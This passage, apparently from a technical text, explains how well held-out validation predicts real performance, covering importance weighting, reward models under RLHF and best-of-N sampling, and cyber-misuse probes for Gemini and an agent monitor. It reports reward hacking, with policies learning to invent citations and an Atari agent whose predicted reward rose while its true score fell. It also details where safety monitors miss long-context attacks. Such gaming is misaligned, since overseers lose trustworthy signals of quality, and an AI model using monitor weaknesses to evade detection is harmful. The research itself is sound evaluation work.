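The second row is the relevant one for a mismatched validation set because it gives the target risk. Its weight is the importance weight from the classifier method, up to a constant. The main obstacle to reweighting was the noise it adds, and the cheap labels reduce that noise.

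The assumptions are the same as for reweighting: covariate shift, overlap between the two data sets, and a π(x) that the developer knows or can estimate well.

Zou and colleagues tested the method in the first row on Portuguese wine data, measuring how well a wine's density distinguishes red from white. They kept the true type for 20% of ordinary wines and 30% of highly rated ones. The AUC was 0.790 (standard error 0.015) from the true labels alone and 0.772 (0.008) with the predictions added. Having every label would have given 0.775 (0.007). Conditions were close to ideal because the predictor was almost perfect (its own AUC was 0.996), the shift was mild and the labelling probabilities were known exactly.

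### Spending the sample on weights

A small target sample can also improve the model. Under *joint shift*, inputs and labels may change together in any way, so the right weight for a pool example is p_T(x, y)/p_S(x, y), which depends on the label as well as the input. This weight can be estimated from labelled target examples, but not from unlabelled inputs alone.

Fang and colleagues, who proved that weighting ignores the part of the target missing from the pool, built a training method around such a sample:

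1. Train a network briefly on the pool and use its features to learn the region that pool examples occupy.
2. Sort the target examples into those inside this region and those outside.
3. During training, choose weights for the pool examples so that the distribution of their losses matches that of the inside examples.
4. Add the outside examples to the training data directly, since no pool example can stand in for them.

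The training objective is

> (n_in / n) · (weighted average loss on the pool) + (1/n) · Σ (losses on the outside examples)

where n_in of the n target examples are inside. If 15 of 20 are inside, the weighted pool counts for three quarters of the objective.

In the earlier example, where the pool covers two of the four squares, weighting alone failed when the missing squares followed the reverse rule. Four labelled target points, one per square, were enough for the new method to learn both versions. In a larger test, a network learned to tell odd digits from even ones. The pool contained only the digits 0 to 3, while the target contained all ten, and the target sample had two examples of each. The method generally did better than weighting alone, training on the target sample alone, and training on the pool and then on the sample. It still did better when Fang and colleagues corrupted 20%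 or 40% of the pool labels. Sorting mistakes did more harm when they put outside examples in the inside group, because the method then becomes more like ordinary weighting.

Fang and colleagues point out that the sample must come from exactly the target distribution and must not be very small. They also warn that using the outside examples for both training and validation may cause overfitting that is hard to notice and overestimate performance on the part of the target that the pool lacks. A developer who uses target labels this way needs others, kept out of training, to measure the result.

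## Do held-out scores for reward models and misuse classifiers predict how they perform in use?

Developers often have no target data to label when they validate *reward models* and *misuse classifiers*, two kinds of system used in AI safety. A reward model scores a language model's answers to guide its further training, so many of the answers it will score do not exist until that training is under way. A misuse classifier flags harmful requests to a language model in use, and its developers rarely have examples of everything that users will send.

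### A target that moves during training

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and the usual training method assumes that

> P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. The validation score is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, and random guessing would score 50% on average.

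Developers then use the reward model in one of two ways. In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes N answers and the user gets the highest-scoring one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights of the language model, called the *policy* during training, so that its answers score higher.

Best-of-n sampling and PPO both shift the mix of answers towards those the reward model overrates. Suppose 1% of the policy's answers contain an invented citation, which people dislike but the reward model scores above everything else. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so the flaw lowers validation accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Best-of-16 sampling returns an invented citation whenever any of the 16 answers has one, which happens 15% of the time. With 100 answers, it happens 63%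 of the time. PPO can teach the policy to invent citations in nearly every answer.

In most distribution shifts, the inputs that become more common have high losses only by chance. When answers are optimised against a reward model, the model's own errors determine which answers become more common, so the covariance between importance weight and loss tends to be large.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the problem as covariate shift with a reward model that cannot represent human judgement exactly. Training finds the best approximation of that judgement for the original policy's answers, but a different approximation would be best once the policy has changed. RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

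*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports this effect in Atari games. Researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score fell sharply.

The usual remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the policy's current answers, which amounts to repeatedly drawing a small target sample. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that too little training between rounds wastes labels, while too much lets the policy reach answers on which the reward model is unreliable. It suggests two warning signs that need no labels: how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and how much several reward models disagree. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's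 latest answers during PPO, and reports faster gains in true reward than with a fixed reward model.

### Does validation accuracy predict the trained model's quality?

Testing whether held-out scores predict a reward model's performance in use requires training a policy on each of many reward models and comparing the quality of the policies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) did this in an artificial setting where they could measure true quality. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as a stand-in for human judgement and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it. They then compared each copy's accuracy with the quality of the policy trained on it.

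The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, since reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. A correlation of 0.61 is still within the range where validation was useful in the small-molecule tasks of Nagarsekar and colleagues. However, this setting made it easier to predict policy quality, because all ten reward models started from the same network and differed only in randomly flipped labels. Human judgement probably differs from a reward model in more systematic ways.

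PPO is harder to predict partly because it moves the policy further. Best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as common as before. PPO has no such limit, and these experiments did not penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point.

Wen and colleagues also tried to build better validation sets. Drawing the validation answers from the model that they were about to train did not consistently help, which makes sense because those answers come from the policy before training and the target is the policy after it. The quality of the compared answers mattered more. The most predictive validation pairs for PPO compared one of the best answers with a middling one, while those for best-of-N sampling compared a middling answer with a poor one. A reward model for PPO has to tell good answers from very good ones, because training moves the policy toward answers of that quality.

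They also worked out what accuracy should imply if the reward model's score were the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If a is the accuracy, their equations reduce to

> share of the apparent improvement that is real = sin²(π · (a − ½))

At 67% accuracy, a quarter of the improvement in score is real, compared with half at 75% and about nine tenths at 90%. Under this model, optimising harder always improves true quality, but by less than the score suggests. That held for one of the reward models standing in for human judgement, but with another, true quality fell noticeably as N increased in best-of-N sampling. The accuracies were similar in both cases, so accuracy alone was not enough to identify which reward models were safe to optimise against.

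Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with a public benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, instead of an artificial setting. Its 1,865 prompts are mostly unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The researchers scored 113 reward models, then used each one to choose among 16 answers to each question on seven other tests, covering mathematics, coding, factual questions and following instructions. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result on those tests was 0.87.

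The results differed when the researchers used PPO to train policies with 17 of the reward models. All the policies started from the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on it produced about equally good policies.

Some of the top-scoring reward models did much worse than that. When the reward model came from a different branch of the policy's model family, or was trained on a different set of prompts, the policy often failed to improve. Scores on other benchmarks did not predict these failures either. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe with their own policy's model and prompts, rather than use the reward model itself.

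They also found signs that selection had inflated scores on the older benchmark, RewardBench. Other developers' reward models ranked less consistently between RewardBench and the new benchmark than the team's own did, which could mean that those developers had been tuning their models to RewardBench.

### Weak labels and new datasets

The answers can also differ from the validation data before any optimisation starts, because a developer may train the reward model on one set of comparisons and use it on a different kind of conversation. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured this for *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a small model labels a larger model's training data. Researchers use this setup as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

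The procedure has four steps:

1. Split one dataset of comparisons into two halves.
2. Train a small reward model, the teacher, on the true labels of one half.
3. Let the teacher label the other half with its estimated probabilities.
4. Train a larger reward model, the student, on those labels only.

The team used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion. Three datasets covered helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three covered harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained on one dataset, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on the other two datasets of the same kind.

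The datasets differ in both their prompts and their labelling. Prompts average 565 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful. People compared answers directly for Anthropic Helpful and graded them for HelpSteer3, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4. The shift therefore mixes covariate shift with concept shift, and the study cannot separate their effects.

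The table shows how many points more accurate the student was than its teacher, using the simplest training method.

| Student and training dataset | Gain on its own test split | Gain on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | 3.1 | 2.0 (PKU-SafeRLHF), 0.0 (RAIL) |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 1.7 | 5.8 (HelpSteer3), 0.6 (Anthropic Helpful) |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 1.7 | 1.5 (Anthropic Helpful), 4.8 (UltraFeedback) |
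| Qwen, Anthropic Harmless | 1.5 | 2.1 (PKU-SafeRLHF), 0.5 (RAIL) |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 0.5 | 5.6 (HelpSteer3), 5.2 (UltraFeedback) |

Across all 12 combinations of model pair and training dataset, the student gained an average of 1.2 points on the test split of its training dataset and 2.4 points on other datasets. The gain was smaller on other datasets in only 7 of 24 cases, so the study's title slightly overstates its results for this method. Differences of half a point mean little, because accuracy varied by up to about 0.8 points between random seeds.

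The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 had an accuracy of 75.7% on that dataset but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing.

Choosing between training methods by their held-out scores could also lead to a bad choice. The next table gives accuracies for Qwen models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. The confidence method adds a term that encourages the student to trust its own confident predictions. In SEAM, the larger model writes reasons for preferring one answer and the smaller model makes the final choice. Anchoring is the remedy the study proposes.

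| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF (own test split) | Anthropic Harmless | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.0% | 63.6% | 81.5% |
| Student, simplest method | 88.8% | 64.9% | 83.4% |
| Student, confidence method | 89.2% | 63.2% | 83.0% |
| Student, SEAM | 91.3% | 55.1% | 78.8% |
| Student, anchoring | 90.2% | 65.0% | 82.4% |

A developer with only PKU-SafeRLHF data would choose SEAM, which scored 3.4 points above the teacher on that dataset but 8.5 points below it on Anthropic Harmless, the clearest reversal in the study. SEAM's results were erratic, and with some training datasets it scored well below the teacher on the same dataset and above it on others.

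Le and colleagues then asked how much of the lost accuracy comes from the weak labels and how much from the change of dataset. They compared each student with a large model trained on true labels from the dataset used for the test. On new datasets, students trained by the simplest method were 6.4 points less accurate than this model. A large model trained on true labels from the original dataset was 5.2 points less accurate, so the change of dataset caused most of the loss and the weak labels added only 1.2 points.

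Their remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps the student close to the network it started from. During training, the developer holds a frozen copy of the original large model and adds a penalty to the loss:

> total loss = preference loss + λ · (average squared distance between the student's and the copy's activations)

The penalty applies to the last layer, and only to the tokens of the answers. It is based on the idea that the original network's features are broadly useful and that training on one dataset distorts them. The developer discards the copy after training, so the method adds about 14% to training time but does not slow the model in use.

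For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. Over all datasets, it reduced the loss from weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2, but it can do little about the other 5.2 points of loss. For example, the Qwen teacher trained on HelpSteer3 scored 59.4% on Anthropic Helpful, while the anchored student scored 56.8%, and changing the penalty's strength or layer did not fix this. A large Qwen model trained on true HelpSteer3 labels scored 58.4%, also below the small teacher.

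The team chose λ by validation on HelpSteer3. The weakest of the three penalties they tried scored best, so an even weaker one might have done better. That setting was also best or tied for best on the other datasets they checked, so here the held-out data ranked the settings well. Early stopping on the same kind of held-out data was less dependable, improving the Llama student on all three helpfulness datasets but making the Qwen student worse on all three.

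The study also tested the reward models on choosing the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts, where anchoring raised the share of correct choices by 2.2 percentage points on average. It did not train any policies, so it does not show whether anchored reward models remain more accurate once optimisation starts to change the answers.

### A misuse probe validated on short prompts

A *probe* is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations on a prompt. It takes very little extra compute, because the language model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. That work informed the probes now running in Gemini.

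The team trained probes on short prompts and on conversations of several turns, then picked the decision threshold and the best random seed using a validation set that contained only short attacks and short harmless prompts. The test set also included conversations, disguised attacks and long prompts, most of them close to a million tokens. The team did not train on long prompts because doing so would have cost too much.

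The table gives each probe's error rates on the test set. A linear probe scores each token with one set of weights and averages the scores. An attention probe learns which tokens should count for more in the average.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Standard attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
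| Attention within short windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Standard attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Standard attention, scored by its highest tokens | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |

The four attention probes score within 1.7 points of each other on short attacks. On long prompts, one misses nearly nine in ten attacks and another flags almost half of harmless requests. Scores on short prompts therefore can't be used to tell which probes are usable on long ones.

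The two worst results both occur because the final score depends on the length of the prompt. A short passage barely changes an average over a million tokens. A maximum over a million tokens is more likely to be high by chance than a maximum over a few hundred, so a threshold set on short prompts is too low for long ones.

Two changes fixed the long-context result. The first was to combine tokens as the probe in the third row does, by taking a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and returning the highest average. A short harmful passage then still affects the score, but a single stray token does not determine it. The second was to train on long prompts, which worked slightly better on long attacks but made training 22 times as expensive.

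The team also used AlphaEvolve, an automated search, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks. The search optimised error rates on datasets that excluded disguised attacks and long harmless prompts but may have included long attacks. If so, this result is weaker evidence that a probe can transfer from short prompts to long ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose language model given the same task, also did worse on long attacks, missing 55% of them compared with 11% of short ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones.

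### Why the validation and test sets differed on purpose

The earlier sections on splits described ways to make validation data resemble the target. Kramár and colleagues deliberately used different distributions for validation and testing, so that no threshold would be tuned to the distribution it was tested on. Even the harmless short prompts differ, with only non-coding prompts in the validation set and only coding prompts in the test set. The test therefore measures how well choices made on the validation set carry over to unfamiliar data, which is closer to what happens after release.

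This makes the reported error rates more trustworthy, but it leaves the validation set poorly suited to choosing between candidates. The team trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. The loss weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The chosen seed had a lower test loss than a seed of median validation loss, by 0.008 on average across designs and by 0.003 for the median design. Switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design lowered the test loss from 0.064 to 0.025.

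The seed with the best test loss was often much better than the seed chosen using validation loss. Part of that gap is luck, because the best of the 100 seeds was picked after seeing their test scores. The team suggests that a better mix of validation data might also have narrowed the gap. Validating on a few long prompts would have taken far less compute than training on them, and the team already had to run every probe on long prompts for the test.

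### One threshold, many false-alarm rates

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) examine in more detail how a threshold behaves on new data. Their probe monitors an AI agent built on Reflection AI's model Beam. They set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless sessions in the validation set, then left it unchanged.

| Harmless sessions | Share flagged |
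|---|---|
| Whole test set | 5.44% |
| Generated by the team's own automated campaign | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 6.93% |
| Supplied by the company Handshake | 9.64% |
| Supplied by the company Gray Swan | 19.30% |
| Coding sessions from an outside collection | 0.56% |

The overall false-alarm rate is close to 5% because the test set has the same mix of sources as the validation set. The rate varies about eightfold between those sources, although the Gray Swan figure is uncertain by more than 8 points either way. On 100,000 harmless sessions, the same threshold would cause about 560 false alarms if the sessions resembled the outside coding sessions and about 6,900 if they resembled the deployment data. A change in the product or its users can therefore change the false-alarm rate even if the probe stays the same.

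Some of these alarms may be correct. A language model labelled the training, validation and test data under one policy, so the scores measure agreement with that labeller. The team looked at passages in harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but the labeller had marked harmless, and many appeared to contain harmful content.

The choice of score also affected which probe looked better. A probe trained with one label per session was better at ranking whole sessions, but a probe trained with a label for each passage was far better at locating the harm. On harmful requests, the passage-trained probe scored 0.900 and the session-trained probe 0.641, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Validation on whole sessions would have favoured the probe that was worse at telling harmful requests from the harmless ones around them.

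Alfano and colleagues found that smaller shifts within the campaign did little harm. For example, training on simulated tools and testing on real ones lowered the score by about 0.01 on the same scale. Changing the source of the sessions lowered it far more. They also compared two training sets of similar size, one made only of campaign sessions and one that mixed in deployment and vendor data. The probe trained only on the campaign scored 0.937 on new campaign sessions and 0.698 on deployment and vendor sessions. The probe with mixed training scored 0.930 and 0.836. The ranking of the two training sets also reversed for both of the other probe designs, so a developer with a validation set drawn only from the campaign would have rejected the mixed data all three times, even though it gave better results on deployment and vendor sessions.
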